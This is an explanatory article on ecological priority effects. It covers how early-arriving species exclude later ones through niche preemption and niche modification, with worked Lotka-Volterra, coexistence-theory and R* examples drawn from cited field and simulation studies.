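# Niche preemption and niche modification: how early-arriving species keep later ones out, and for how long

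## What are priority effects, niche preemption and niche modification?

In ecology, a priority effect is an effect of species on one another that depends on the order or timing of their arrival at a site. Two bare fields with the same soil, climate and incoming seeds can grow different plants for years because different seeds happened to land first. Ecologists usually sort the causes into two mechanisms. In niche preemption, an early species reduces the resources or space that later species also need. In niche modification, an early species changes local conditions, which affects which later species can live there. The species already established is called the resident, and the one that arrives afterwards is called the latecomer.

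Preemption is easiest to see in plants that compete for nitrogen. In *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late*, Delory, Weidlich and colleagues (2019) grew native grassland plants in 18-litre pots with South African ragwort, a perennial that came to central Europe in imported sheep's wool. They sowed the ragwort 21 days before the natives in some pots and 21 days after them in others, then cut and weighed the shoots 60 days after the first sowing. In both cases, the plants sown second grew poorly and had less nitrogen in their shoots, as expected if the earlier plants had already taken up much of the nitrogen the soil could supply.

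Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, got a similar result in garden plots in southern China. When they planted the invader 21 days after seven native species, its biomass was 55 to 88 percent lower than when they planted everything on the same day. The reduction was smaller with added nitrogen (55 to 74 percent) than without it (75 to 88 percent). Wei and colleagues think the added nitrogen replaced what the natives had used up. That is plausible but goes slightly beyond their data, because they did not measure soil nitrogen, and arrival order had no significant effect on the nitrogen content of the invader's leaves. The late plants were also three weeks younger at harvest, but the team expects this to matter little because growth had slowed so much by then.

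Ghost shrimp provide an example of niche modification. In 1984 the marine ecologist Charles Peterson described how they rework the seabed sediment they live in, which affects the bivalves (clams and their relatives) that might also live there. Ghost shrimp can reach densities of 500 animals per square metre. They dig tunnels up to 90 centimetres deep and continually turn over the sediment. A young clam that arrives among them may find enough food and space, but it has to settle in sediment the shrimp have changed.

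Ghost shrimp do seem to change the chemistry of the sediment, but only very close to their burrows. Castorani, Hovel and colleagues (2014), in *Disturbance facilitates the coexistence of antagonistic ecosystem engineers in California estuaries*, took sediment cores from the mounds around the burrows and from spots about three centimetres away. The mounds held less fine sediment, organic matter and ammonium. But the study found no difference in any of these between whole patches of shrimp and whole patches of eelgrass, a rooted seagrass. Because it looked at eelgrass and not clams, it does not bear directly on Peterson's case.

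Their transplants also show that a species can change its environment without causing a priority effect. When they planted eelgrass in ghost shrimp beds, the shrimp declined and the eelgrass spread outwards at about 39 centimetres a year; only the smallest plantings died out. When they put shrimp into eelgrass, the shrimp failed to persist. Both species alter the sediment, but eelgrass won whichever species was there first, and a priority effect requires the outcome to depend on the order of arrival.

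### Inhibition and facilitation

Community assembly is the build-up of a local community as species arrive from the surrounding region. The species pool is the set of species in that region that could colonise the site. Ecologists need this concept to identify the effects of arrival history. If a fish is missing from a pond because it cannot reach the pond or survive in it, its absence is not due to which species arrived first.

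Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, call a priority effect inhibitory when the early species harms the establishment, growth or reproduction of the later one, and facilitative when it helps. Most research has dealt with inhibition. Nobody knows how common or how strong facilitation is in nature, but there are clear cases of it. Desert shrubs cast shade in which drought-sensitive annual plants can grow. On the leaves of ribwort plantain, early strains of a powdery mildew help later strains that would rarely take hold without them.

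Within one pair of species, the early arrival can help or harm the later one, depending on which species comes first. In ponds that Alford and Wilbur stocked for experiments in 1985, toad hatchlings grew and survived better if they went in before the larvae of a leopard frog, and the frog larvae did best if they went in after the toads.

Delory and colleagues put a number on the sign and the strength of such effects. They call it the cost of arriving late:

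P = (Y_late − Y_together) / (Y_late + Y_together)

Here Y is a measure of how well a species did, such as the dry weight of its shoots. Y_late is its value when the species arrived second, and Y_together is its value when the species arrived at the same time as its competitors. P lies between −1 and +1. If a latecomer reaches 1 gram where it would have reached 3 grams in a simultaneous start, P is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3), or −0.5. If it produces nothing, P is −1. Positive values mean facilitation. The comparison is fair only between plants of the same age, so Delory and colleagues ran two sets of simultaneous pots, one for each sowing date. Their late plants and the matching controls had both grown for 39 days.

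Some ecologists use the term more narrowly. In modern coexistence theory, a mathematical framework for predicting when competitors can live together, a priority effect occurs only when the early species stops the later one from establishing at all. The cause must also be positive frequency dependence, which means that a species grows faster, relative to its competitor, the more common it already is. Stroud and colleagues think this definition is too narrow because it excludes the shrubs and the mildew. The difference matters when asking whether first arrivals keep a site. The ragwort pots easily meet the broad definition, but it is unclear whether they would meet the narrow one, because a plant that is stunted after 60 days may still be on its way to taking over.

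### Fukami's classification

The distinction ecologists now make between niche preemption and niche modification comes from Tadashi Fukami's 2015 review, *Historical contingency in community assembly*. The review builds on an older idea that a species' niche has two parts, its requirements (what it needs from its environment) and its impacts (what it does to that environment). A grass, for example, requires nitrogen, water and light, and its impacts include shade and soil that is drier and lower in nitrogen.

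Preemption acts between species that have similar requirements and similar impacts. The resident uses a resource that both species need, leaving less for the latecomer. Preemption is always inhibitory because this shortage is its only effect on the latecomer. Since the species also have similar impacts, whichever arrives first should be able to inhibit the other, as happened with the ragwort and the native plants.

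Niche modification occurs when a resident species changes a condition that matters to a latecomer whose requirements overlap little with its own, whether or not the resident itself depends on that condition. The change can inhibit or help the latecomer. According to Helsen, Hermy and Honnay (2016), in *A test of priority effect persistence in semi-natural grasslands*, preemption keeps out other species of the same niche, while modification affects species of different niches.

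Resident species often both preempt and modify niches. A legume takes water, light and phosphorus from its neighbours, but it also houses bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, a pot experiment with 15 species, started from the hypothesis that legumes cause weaker priority effects than grasses because they leave the soil less depleted, whereas grasses fill it with dense roots. More generally, Stroud and colleagues state that a resident helps a latecomer only if the good it does by changing the site outweighs the harm it does by using up resources.

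The sign of a priority effect does not always identify its mechanism. If a latecomer does better after a resident than it would have done in a simultaneous start, some niche modification must be involved, since preemption cannot help a latecomer. If it does worse, either mechanism or both could be responsible. This overlap is one reason some ecologists regard the classification as artificial.

A species known to change soil may not have changed it in a given field. In *The Importance of Being First*, a four-year field experiment, researchers sowed legumes, grasses or other broad-leaved plants first. In the first year, the legume-first and control plots had more plant matter above ground than the others. Legumes fix nitrogen, which could have enriched the soil, but soil tests in 2012 and 2014 found no significant effect of sowing order on carbon, nitrogen or potassium. The researchers attributed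 the extra growth to which species were in the plots.

Fukami predicted from this classification that arrival order would have different effects under preemption and modification. Under preemption, a resident excludes species much like itself, so arrival order should mostly determine which species of a given type is present. For example, one tall grass might grow instead of another, with about the same hay yield. Under modification, a resident changes the site for species unlike itself, so arrival order can determine which types of species are present. This can in turn affect how the ecosystem works, such as how fast dead matter decays or how much nitrogen moves through the soil.

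Some evidence supports the part about preemption. Fukami and three colleagues reported in 2005 that experimental grassland plots with different histories kept different species, while the traits of those species became more alike. This would happen if each role in the community went to whichever suitable species arrived first. It would also happen if the site favoured certain traits regardless of which species had them, so the pattern does not show which mechanism was responsible.

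An experiment on wood-decaying fungi, published by Fukami and colleagues in 2010, is harder to interpret. The order in which the fungi arrived changed how they decomposed the wood, and so changed how the ecosystem worked. If all fungi that live on dead wood count as one type, preemption among them should have left the rate of decay roughly unchanged. But if ecologists group the fungi by the compounds they can digest or the chemicals they release, there are several types, and the result is expected. The prediction is therefore only as precise as the sorting of species into types, and ecologists have a lot of freedom in how they do that.

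### Where the ideas came from

Ecologists have argued for about a century over whether a site's history affects which species end up there. Frederic Clements, an American plant ecologist, held in 1916 that vegetation develops through a fixed series of stages towards an end point set by climate, called the climax. In his scheme, early plants mattered a great deal because they prepared the ground for the next stage, but they could not change the end point. Henry Gleason argued in 1926 that each species comes and goes independently, according to what it tolerates and whether its seeds reach the site, so two similar sites might well end up different. Montgomery Slatkin used the term "priority effect" in 1974, in a mathematical model of two competitors spread over many patches of habitat. Peterson's study of ghost shrimp followed in 1984, and Fukami's review brought this work together in 2015.

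By then other fields had their own words for much the same thing. Palaeobiologists call it incumbency, as when dinosaurs held roles that birds and mammals filled only after the mass extinction. Immunologists use cross-protection for cases where one infection protects against another. Evolutionary ecologists use monopolization for cases where an early population adapts to the site and so becomes better able to keep latecomers out. Stroud and colleagues mapped which of 902 studies on such subjects tend to be cited together, and found that polar biologists had worked almost entirely apart from everyone else.

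Peterson's paper was part of a dispute over what would prove that one environment can support more than one lasting community. The year before, Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa had reviewed the evidence and required that the different communities occur in the same environment. Peterson pointed out that this requirement rules out some of the best candidates by definition. Sediment full of ghost shrimp, for example, differs from sediment without them because the shrimp change it. On this view, conditions that the organisms control are part of the system, and only conditions they do not affect, such as the climate or the tides, belong to the environment that has to be the same. Without this distinction, niche modification could never count as a cause of lasting differences between communities.

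### What arrival order can lead to

Fukami's review lists three possible long-term outcomes for communities that differ because of arrival order. One is alternative stable states, which are different lasting communities that can form from the same species pool under the same external conditions. Beisner (2003) explains that a stable community returns to its old configuration after a small disturbance but may shift to another after a large one. Hart (1992) described a likely case in streams, where some patches of the stream bed carry a large alga and others carry small animals that stay in one place and graze the bed down to a low lawn of microscopic algae. Whichever settles first, the grazers or the large alga, excludes the other.

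A community may also never reach a stable composition. In compositional cycles, species keep replacing one another in a repeating sequence, so two sites with the same species pool can be at different points in the same cycle. Most examples come from models, such as those Steiner and Leibold published in 2004, in which species with different sets of predators repeatedly displace each other.

Alternative transient states are communities that differ for many generations because of arrival history but would eventually converge. Fukami and Mifuyu Nakajima argued in 2011 that ecologists had paid too little attention to these states. In 2013 they gave an example from computer simulations, in which complicated interactions between plants and soil delayed the convergence of plant communities. Field examples are harder to identify. In *The Importance of Being First*, the effect of sowing order on plant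 growth appeared in the first year, disappeared in the second and returned in another form in the third. The effect was transient in the everyday sense, but four years is only a few generations for most grassland plants, too few to meet the definition.

To an observer, a transient state that lasts fifty years looks the same as a stable one. To tell them apart, an ecologist has to find out whether the missing species would increase if a few individuals got in.

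## What separates lasting exclusion from a long delay?

A resident species keeps a latecomer out for good only if the latecomer's numbers fall every time a few individuals get in. If its numbers rise, however slowly, the resident has only delayed it. Ecologists check this with an invasion test. They let one species grow alone until its population levels off, then add a few individuals of the other species and see whether their numbers increase. They then swap the roles and repeat the test.

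If each species can increase from rarity where the other is established, the two coexist. If only one of them can, that species takes over regardless of which arrived first, and a head start for its competitor only delays the takeover. The first arrival keeps the site only if neither species can increase from rarity, a condition ecologists call mutual non-invasibility. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, count only this case as a priority effect.

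The test can mislead if the second species starves, because that would look like a priority effect. To prevent this, Grainger and colleagues, who worked with yeasts that live in flower nectar, had to keep replacing the nutrients that the resident yeast used up. The test can also mislead when the latecomer has a strong Allee effect, meaning that its population shrinks when it is small. Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* that a handful of such latecomers will die out even if the two species could coexist once both were numerous.

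Ecologists often measure competition for a short time, fit a model, and use it to calculate how fast a species would grow when rare. Adler and colleagues reviewed 84 studies that applied modern coexistence theory to real communities. Of the 64 that fitted a new model, only six checked it against independent data. A claim that one species cannot invade another may therefore rest on a growth rate that nobody has observed.

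### Two competitors in the Lotka-Volterra model

The usual starting point for such calculations is a model of competition named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. In its simplest form, both species grow at the same rate and limit themselves equally strongly:

dN₁/dt = r N₁ (1 − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r N₂ (1 − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two species, and r is the growth rate of each without crowding. With self-limitation set to 1, either species alone levels off at a density of 1. The number a₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1, and a₂₁ is the reverse. A value of 1.5 means that a member of the other species does 1.5 times as much harm as a member of the same species.

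Suppose that a₁₂ is 1.5 and a₂₁ is 1.2. Species 2 is established at a density of 1, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N₁ is close to zero, so they barely crowd one another, and their growth rate per individual is r(1 − 1.5), or −0.5r. They die out. If the roles are swapped, the growth rate per individual of species 2 is r(1 − 1.2), or −0.2r, so it dies out too. Whichever species establishes first therefore keeps the other out.

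If the effect of species 1 on species 2 is lowered from 1.2 to 0.9, species 1 still cannot invade. But species 2 now grows at r(1 − 0.9), or 0.1r, when it is rare, so it excludes species 1 regardless of which arrives first.

Species 2 may take a long time to increase among established plants of species 1. If its intrinsic growth rate, r, is 1 per year, a small population would double about every eight months on empty ground. Among established plants of species 1, it would double every seven years if the competition effect were 0.9, and every 69 years if it were 0.99. At 1.01, the population would halve every 69 years. For decades, an observer could hardly tell the last two cases apart, though 0.99 leads to a delay and 1.01 to lasting exclusion.

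The calculation uses Lotka-Volterra equations, but the test does not depend on them. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* explains that the test depends only on whether the rare species' growth rate is positive or negative, which can be found even for populations that the equations describe badly.

### How many latecomers does it take?

A latecomer that fails in small numbers may succeed in large ones. The symmetric case, in which both competition effects are 1.5, shows this most clearly. Subtracting the growth rate per individual of species 2 from that of species 1 gives:

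r(1 − N₁ − 1.5N₂) − r(1 − N₂ − 1.5N₁) = 0.5r(N₁ − N₂)

The more numerous species always has the higher growth rate, so its lead keeps widening, a pattern called positive frequency dependence. A latecomer can win only if it arrives in greater numbers than the established resident. If their numbers were exactly equal, both species would settle at a density of 0.4, but the slightest disturbance would give one of them a lead that kept growing.

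When the effects are 1.5 and 1.2, the same subtraction gives r(0.2N₁ − 0.5N₂), so species 1 has to outnumber species 2 by more than 2.5 to 1 to win. Either resident can keep out a few stray individuals, but species 1 is much easier to displace. Species 2 can displace it by arriving at just over 40 percent of its density, whereas species 1 would have to arrive at more than 2.5 times the density of a resident species 2.

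Time of arrival does not appear in these equations. A central point of Zou and Rudolf's *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects* (2023) is that a head start matters in the standard theory only if it lets the early species become more numerous. Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, left out the head start entirely. They started both species at the same moment, one at a density of 1 and the other at 0.2, and then reversed the densities. Each time, the species that started at the higher density won.

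Ke and Letten's example also shows that the outcome depends on whether each species limits its competitor more than it limits itself. The competition effects were 0.96 and 0.8, both below 1, but each species limited itself by only 0.64. When Ke and Letten raised self-limitation to 1.4 and changed nothing else, the two species coexisted.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

To compare pairs that differ in self-limitation, call the effect of each species on itself a₁₁ and a₂₂. Mutual non-invasibility then requires that a₁₂ is greater than a₂₂ and that a₂₁ is greater than a₁₁. Ecologists usually rewrite these conditions with two quantities defined by Peter Chesson, who developed much of modern coexistence theory:

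ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

f₂/f₁ = √(a₁₁a₁₂ / a₂₂a₂₁)

The first, ρ, is called niche overlap and compares competition between the species with competition within them. When ρ is below 1, each species on average limits itself more than it limits the other, which stabilises coexistence. Above 1, the opposite is true, which ecologists call destabilisation. The fitness ratio, f₂/f₁, measures the fitness difference, the overall competitive advantage of one species over the other regardless of which is more common. Species 2 has the advantage if the ratio is above 1.

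Multiplying ρ by f₂/f₁ gives a₁₂/a₂₂, and dividing ρ by f₂/f₁ gives a₂₁/a₁₁. Mutual non-invasibility requires both results to exceed 1, so:

1/ρ < f₂/f₁ < ρ

This can hold only if ρ is above 1. The three examples come out as follows:

| Effect of species 2 on 1 | Effect of species 1 on 2 | 1/ρ | f₂/f₁ | ρ | Result from rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.34 | The first arrival keeps the site |
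| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.16 | Species 2 wins in either order |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.50 | The first arrival keeps the site |

With effects of 1.5 and 0.9, ρ is still above 1, so being common helps each species, but it does not help species 1 enough to make up for its lower fitness. Positive frequency dependence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for lasting exclusion by the first arrival.

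It is hard to say how often real species meet this condition, partly because few ecologists have looked. According to Grainger and colleagues, earlier tests of coexistence theory reported destabilisation in an average of 17 percent of species interactions. The researchers behind those tests wanted to explain coexistence, so they usually dropped these pairs from further analysis.

### Where preemption and modification fit in

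*A framework for priority effects* (Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling, 2016) uses these two quantities to explain how niche modification and niche preemption lead to priority effects. Niche modification is destabilising when each species changes the site in its own favour. For example, some fire-adapted plants drop dry litter that helps fires spread, while some fire-sensitive plants suppress fire by keeping the air around them moist. If such effects are strong enough, whichever kind gets a head start can exclude the other, even if one is a much better competitor.

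Preemption is symmetric when two species need the same things and do about equally well at the site, so that either could use up what the other needs. Fukami and colleagues treat these conditions as equalising, meaning they bring the fitness ratio closer to 1, so less destabilisation is needed for arrival order to decide the winner. With a fitness ratio of 1.3, ρ must be above 1.3, but with a ratio of 1.02, a ρ of 1.03 is enough.

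On this account, similarity makes lasting exclusion easier, but some destabilisation is still needed. If two species are identical, ρ and the fitness ratio are both 1, and a rare latecomer neither increases nor declines on average. The resident starts with greater numbers, but nothing restores that advantage if chance erodes it.

Fukami and colleagues applied the idea to an experiment on riverside plants by Judith Sarneel and others, in which priority effects were stronger on dry soil than on wet soil. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that dry soil may have made the species perform more alike, so that even mild destabilisation was enough for arrival order to matter.

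They also predicted that communities resist change best when destabilisation and equalisation are both strong. The Lotka-Volterra example is consistent with this. With a ρ of 1.34 and a fitness ratio of 1.12, species 2 could displace an established species 1 by arriving at 40 percent of species 1's density. If only ρ changes, rising to 2, species 2 needs to arrive at about 64 percent. If the fitness ratio also falls to 1, it needs more than 100 percent. Both changes help species 1, the weaker competitor, whose hold on a site was easier to break than species 2's.

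An experiment with spider mites suggests that preemption can help species coexist. *Order of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche preemption* followed two closely related species on tomato plants for two generations. Arrival order did not cause priority effects in the narrow sense, as the researchers had expected it to. Their analysis instead predicted that the two species would coexist when the weaker competitor arrived first and took up space. Preemption seems to have offset the weaker species' competitive disadvantage, as an equalising force should, without excluding the stronger species.

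### Can the two quantities be separated?

The 2016 framework is most useful if destabilisation and fitness differences can change separately. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, argue that the two almost never do. They used a model by Robert MacArthur in which two species feed on a range of resources, such as seeds of different sizes. Each species prefers one size, and medium seeds are the most plentiful.

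Suppose both species prefer medium seeds, and their niche overlap and fitness ratio are both 1. Shifting species 2's preference by one unit changes both quantities, given the niche widths and resource range that Song and colleagues use in their illustrations. Overlap falls to 0.78, which by itself would favor coexistence. But species 2 now prefers scarcer seeds, which gives species 1 a fitness advantage of 1.49. Coexistence would require an advantage below 1/0.78, or 1.28, so species 2 dies out.

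Overlap in MacArthur's model can never exceed 1, so this example concerns coexistence, not priority effects. But Song and colleagues report the same problem in more general resource models, and Ke and Letten's formulas are consistent with this finding. For two species that share two resources, their consumption rates affect both ρ and the fitness ratio, while the supply of each resource affects only the fitness ratio.

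Chesson argues that two quantities can share causes and still be independent, as long as one can vary while the other stays fixed. Song and colleagues accept that this is possible, but only under strict conditions. In their version of MacArthur's model, for example, the fitness ratio changes alone if the range of available resources shifts while the species' preferences and niche widths stay exactly the same. They doubt that such conditions are often met in nature, and conclude that stabilisation and equalisation are better seen as summaries of competition's effects than as causes of those effects.

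Adler and colleagues, who include Song, agree that there is no single correct way to split a growth rate into niche and fitness differences, and that the split cannot explain biologically why species coexist. They still find it useful for comparing very different communities, provided it suits the question. They say that for some questions, such as whether a warmer climate helps two species coexist, it is enough to find out whether each species can still invade the other.

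The same goes for lasting exclusion. The invasion test depends only on whether a₁₂ exceeds a₂₂ and a₂₁ exceeds a₁₁, not on how the four numbers are later combined, so the objection does not affect it. The objection does more to weaken the simple pairing of niche modification with destabilisation. Studies of plants and soil in the review by Adler and colleagues found that changes to the soil often favoured one competitor, sometimes enough to exclude its rival. A resident that changes its site may therefore make itself harder to displace, or it may improve the site for a better competitor.

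### Does a priority effect have to last?

Ecologists also disagree about whether an effect that eventually fades is a priority effect. Early researchers required communities to stay different for at least one complete turnover of individuals. Experiments with plants and other long-lived organisms rarely run that long. According to Stroud and colleagues, many mathematical ecologists are stricter and don't count an effect as a priority effect if the two communities would eventually converge, even if that takes centuries.

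Stroud and colleagues reject the strict definition as a guide to real communities. They say ecologists adopted it because equilibria are easier to analyse, but that fires, floods and other disturbances usually interrupt a community before it reaches one. Temporary differences can also have lasting effects. Plants that hold a site temporarily may change its soil microbes and small animals, or leave the community in a different condition when the climate shifts.

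Part of this dispute is about a definition, so both sides could agree on what happened in any given field, but the definition chosen affects which experiments count as evidence. Zou and Rudolf collected 268 experimental studies of priority effects and could compare the duration of 257 with the lifespans of the organisms. Of these, 109 lasted one generation or less and 121 lasted more than five. Most of the 121 were on microbes, plankton and other fast breeders, and only 11 were long-term studies of land plants.

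Short experiments may also be measuring the effects of differences in traits such as size, rather than positive frequency dependence. A plant that germinates two weeks before another has had no time to reproduce, but it is taller and casts more shade. An older tadpole may eat faster than a younger one. In such cases the order of arrival changes the strength of competition, so a₁₂ and a₂₁ are no longer fixed. Zou and Rudolf call these effects trait-dependent, and those that work through the number of individuals frequency-dependent.

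A trait-dependent advantage may have to be re-established in every generation. Zou and Rudolf simulated two species that emerged anew each year, and whichever emerged first fed faster. A species that had settled the site years earlier could still lose to one that emerged earlier each season. The 21-day head starts in Delory and colleagues' ragwort pots were far shorter than a generation, so they too may have worked through traits rather than numbers.

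### What simulations of transient states showed

If most communities never reach equilibrium, theories about equilibrium may not describe them. Fukami and Nakajima (2011) tested this in *Community assembly* by simulating 30 plant species colonising a ring of 2,000 cells. Each cell had its own growing conditions and room for one plant. Every year, each species had a 5 percent chance of receiving 20 seeds from outside, and each established plant produced 50 seeds.

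In Fukami and Nakajima's simulations, a plant kept its cell until it died. The vacant cell then went to whichever arriving species suited it best. In some runs, a species got a bonus if it already grew in a neighbouring cell, to represent plants changing the soil to their own benefit. For each set of species, Fukami and Nakajima assembled ten communities and ran them for 1,600 years, by which time they had stopped changing in any important way. To measure how much the communities differed, they divided the total number of species in all ten by the average number in one, so a result of 1 means all ten held the same species.

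The communities headed for a single stable state unless the model included the soil bonus, which produced alternative stable states. This result illustrates the idea that holding space only delays a better competitor while changing the site can exclude it for good, more than it tests it, because the soil bonus was the only source of positive frequency dependence that Fukami and Nakajima built in.

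Other factors also affected how varied the communities were before they settled. When plants died less often, cells came free more slowly, and communities that would end up equally varied could differ in variation for about 150 years. In one comparison, communities with weaker soil effects, lower mortality and more uniform ground were more varied until about year 70 but ended up less varied. An ecologist who visited in year 60 and assumed the communities were stable would have misjudged where history had the more lasting effect.

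Fukami and Nakajima argue that 60 years is a nontrivial period in their model. By then, nearly all the original plants have died and each species has had about three chances to arrive from outside, while a species needs only three years to fill its available space. They call each year a generation, but at the lower death rate of 10 percent a year, an average plant lives for ten years, so 60 years is about six lifetimes.

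They found a similar reversal in a standard model of grazed vegetation, which contains no separate species:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − cx²/(x² + 1)

Here x is the amount of vegetation, K is the most the site can support, and c is the intensity of grazing. When c is 1.63, there are two stable states, and the starting amount determines which one the vegetation reaches. When c is 1.60, there is only one, but vegetation that starts out sparse stays for a while at a level where growth barely exceeds grazing. Sites with different starting amounts therefore become more different before they converge, and for part of that time they differ more than sites with two stable states do.

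How much the difference between lasting exclusion and a long delay matters in the field depends on how often something clears the ground. On a floodplain where a major flood removes the plants about every 60 years, a latecomer that needs a century to take over never will, even if it would pass the invasion test every time.

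## Can an early arrival keep others out by using up resources alone?

When two species compete for one resource, the species that can live on the least of it should eventually win, whichever arrives first. Ecologists compare species by R*, the lowest resource level at which a species can maintain its population. An established resident's population grows until it has reduced the resource to its own R*. A latecomer with a higher R* can't maintain its population at that level and dies out, but one with a lower R* can still grow, reducing the resource further until the resident dies out.

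A standard model for microbes gives the growth rate per individual at resource level R:

growth rate = μR/(K + R) − m

Here μ is the maximum growth rate and m is the rate at which individuals die or wash away. K is the half-saturation constant, the resource level at which growth before losses reaches half its maximum. A population holds steady when its growth rate is zero, which gives:

R* = mK/(μ − m)

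Suppose both species have a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per hour and a loss rate of 0.1 per hour. K is 1.0 for the resident and 0.8 for the latecomer, so their R* values are 0.25 and 0.20. When the resident holds the resource at 0.25, the latecomer grows at 0.5 × 0.25/(0.8 + 0.25) − 0.1, or about 0.019 per hour, and doubles every 36 hours. If the species arrive in the opposite order, the resource stands at 0.20 and the weaker competitor declines at about 0.017 per hour.

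A latecomer that starts with one individual for every million residents catches up in about 725 hours, or 30 days. A resident lead ten times larger adds only about 121 hours, the time the latecomer takes to multiply its numbers by ten. Both figures are slightly too low, because the latecomer's advantage shrinks a little as the resource level falls. Similarity between the species lengthens the delay far more. With a K of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the latecomer would need nearly two years to close the same gap.

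The formula for R* does not include the rate at which the resource arrives. A richer supply feeds more residents, but they still eat the resource down to the same level, so their greater numbers do not protect them. In *MacArthur's consumer-resource model*, Sakarchi and Germain give a version of R* equal to the energy an individual needs divided by the energy it captures per unit of resource density. A species can therefore lower its R* by needing less energy or by capturing more.

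### A field test with grasses

Wedin and Tilman (1993), in *Competition among Grasses along a Nitrogen Gradient*, tested the rule with four perennial grasses over five years. They grew each species alone and in pairs, on soils from pure sand to pure black soil, and gave some plots extra nitrogen. They sowed some pairs together, sowed one species into a year-old stand of the other, or grew two stands side by side for a year and then removed the divider. They also measured how much nitrogen each species left in the soil when it grew alone.

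On the unfertilised soils, little bluestem left less nitrate and ammonium, the main forms of nitrogen that plants take up, than Kentucky bluegrass or quackgrass did. By the fifth year it had displaced or greatly reduced both, whatever the starting conditions. Quackgrass did the same to rough bentgrass, which left more nitrate. Bluegrass and quackgrass left similar amounts of nitrate, and neither displaced the other. In those plots the initial differences lasted all five years.

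In the fertilised plots, by contrast, the five-year result for three of the four species pairs depended on how the plots had started. Nitrogen was plentiful there, but the heavier growth and dead litter cast deep shade. In the fourth pair, rough bentgrass lost to quackgrass every time.

The R* rule does not fit light well, because it assumes that all plants draw on a common pool, and a tall plant intercepts light before it reaches a seedling below. Wedin and Tilman therefore could not rule out that preemption matters in competition for light. They use "resource preemption" only for this kind of unequal access, whereas Fukami's classification also includes a grass that draws down nitrogen. Five years is also too short to tell whether the shade would have excluded the latecomers or only delayed them.

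### Why equal competitors drift

The standoff between bluegrass and quackgrass is roughly what the R* rule implies for equal competitors. If both species have the same R*, the latecomer's numbers change only through chance births and deaths.

In a closed population of equal competitors, the resident still has the better odds, because a species' chance of eventually taking over equals its share of the population. A latecomer that makes up one in a thousand individuals has a one-in-a-thousand chance. But a resident that has fallen from 99 percent of the population to 60 percent by luck is as likely to fall further as to recover. This is why Fukami argued in his 2015 review that similarity alone produces alternative transient states rather than alternative stable ones.

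Drift is extremely slow in a large population. Among a million individuals, it takes something like a million generations to eliminate one of two equally common species. The two species are also unlikely to have exactly the same R*, and over such a long time even a tiny difference would probably eliminate the one with the higher R* before drift eliminated either.

### A resource that never settles

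The R* rule also assumes that the resource settles at a steady level. Ke and Letten simulated two consumers of a single resource that regrows, as algae do. One consumer lets the resource settle. The other, which grows poorly when the resource is very plentiful, makes it swing between scarcity and abundance. Their parameter values give an R* of about 0.10 for the first consumer and 0.16 for the second, so the rule predicts that the first should always win. But each consumer does better under the conditions it creates, and the outcome depended on which started with a population of 500 and which with 1.

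*Negative storage effects and multiple stable states from delays in resource dynamics* reports another exception, from simulations that include seasons. The species coexisted when the consumers depleted the resource quickly, but slow depletion could lead to more than one stable state. Both exceptions can occur with a single resource, and both depend on when it is scarce as well as how scarce it is.

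### Two resources

When two species share two resources, the early one can permanently exclude the later one, even if populations and resource levels reach a steady state. This happens when each species consumes more of the resource that its rival depends on.

Suppose a unit of resource A is worth 0.8 to species 1 and 0.2 to species 2, and a unit of resource B is worth 0.2 to species 1 and 0.8 to species 2. Each individual of species 1 consumes 0.3 units of A and 0.7 of B, while each individual of species 2 consumes 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B. To find the harm one individual does to another, multiply the amount of each resource it removes by what that resource is worth to the other, and add the results:

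Effect of species 1 on itself: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

Effect of species 2 on species 1: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The numbers for species 2 are the same, so each species limits its rival more than itself. Niche overlap, ρ, is 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and the fitness ratio is 1, so neither species can invade the other. If the two species swap their consumption but keep their needs, each limits itself more than its rival, and they coexist.

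| Share of its own favourite resource in what each species consumes | Effect on itself | Effect on its rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | The first arrival keeps the site |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The species drift |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | The species coexist |

For any symmetric pair like this one, a species' effect on its rival minus its effect on itself is (2w − 1)(1 − 2c), where w is the value of its favourite resource, when the two resources' values add up to 1, and c is that resource's share of what the species consumes. The difference is zero if the two species have the same needs (w = 0.5) or consume the resources in the same proportions (c = 0.5), so lasting exclusion of this kind requires them to differ in both.

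Whether arrival order decides the winner also depends on the supply of the two resources. In one of Ke and Letten's examples, each species gets twice as much from its favourite resource as from the other but consumes more of its rival's favourite. Here ρ is 1.09, so arrival order decides the winner only if the fitness ratio is between 0.92 and 1.09. With the resources supplied at 0.3 and 0.38, the ratio is 0.85, and species 1 wins whichever arrives first. Changing only the supply, to 0.248 and 0.245, raises the ratio to 1.01, and the first arrival keeps the site.

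### How common is this arrangement?

When a species uses up mostly the resources that benefit it least, Sakarchi and Germain think the usual explanation is waste, meaning that the species makes a resource unavailable without growing on it. In their example, a wild pig destroys groundhog habitat as it digs for food, and groundhogs destroy the pig's food as they dig tunnels. Both species have to waste what the other needs, and Sakarchi and Germain expect such pairs to meet rarely, except perhaps among microbes. But under the definitions used here, a pig that destroys a burrow is modifying a niche, so part of their explanation involves more than resource use.

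The arrangement makes more sense for essential nutrients, which cannot replace one another. A microbe whose growth is limited by carbon still has to take up nitrogen to build its cells. If those cells contain a lot of nitrogen, the microbe can use up the nitrogen that limits a competitor's growth without wasting any.

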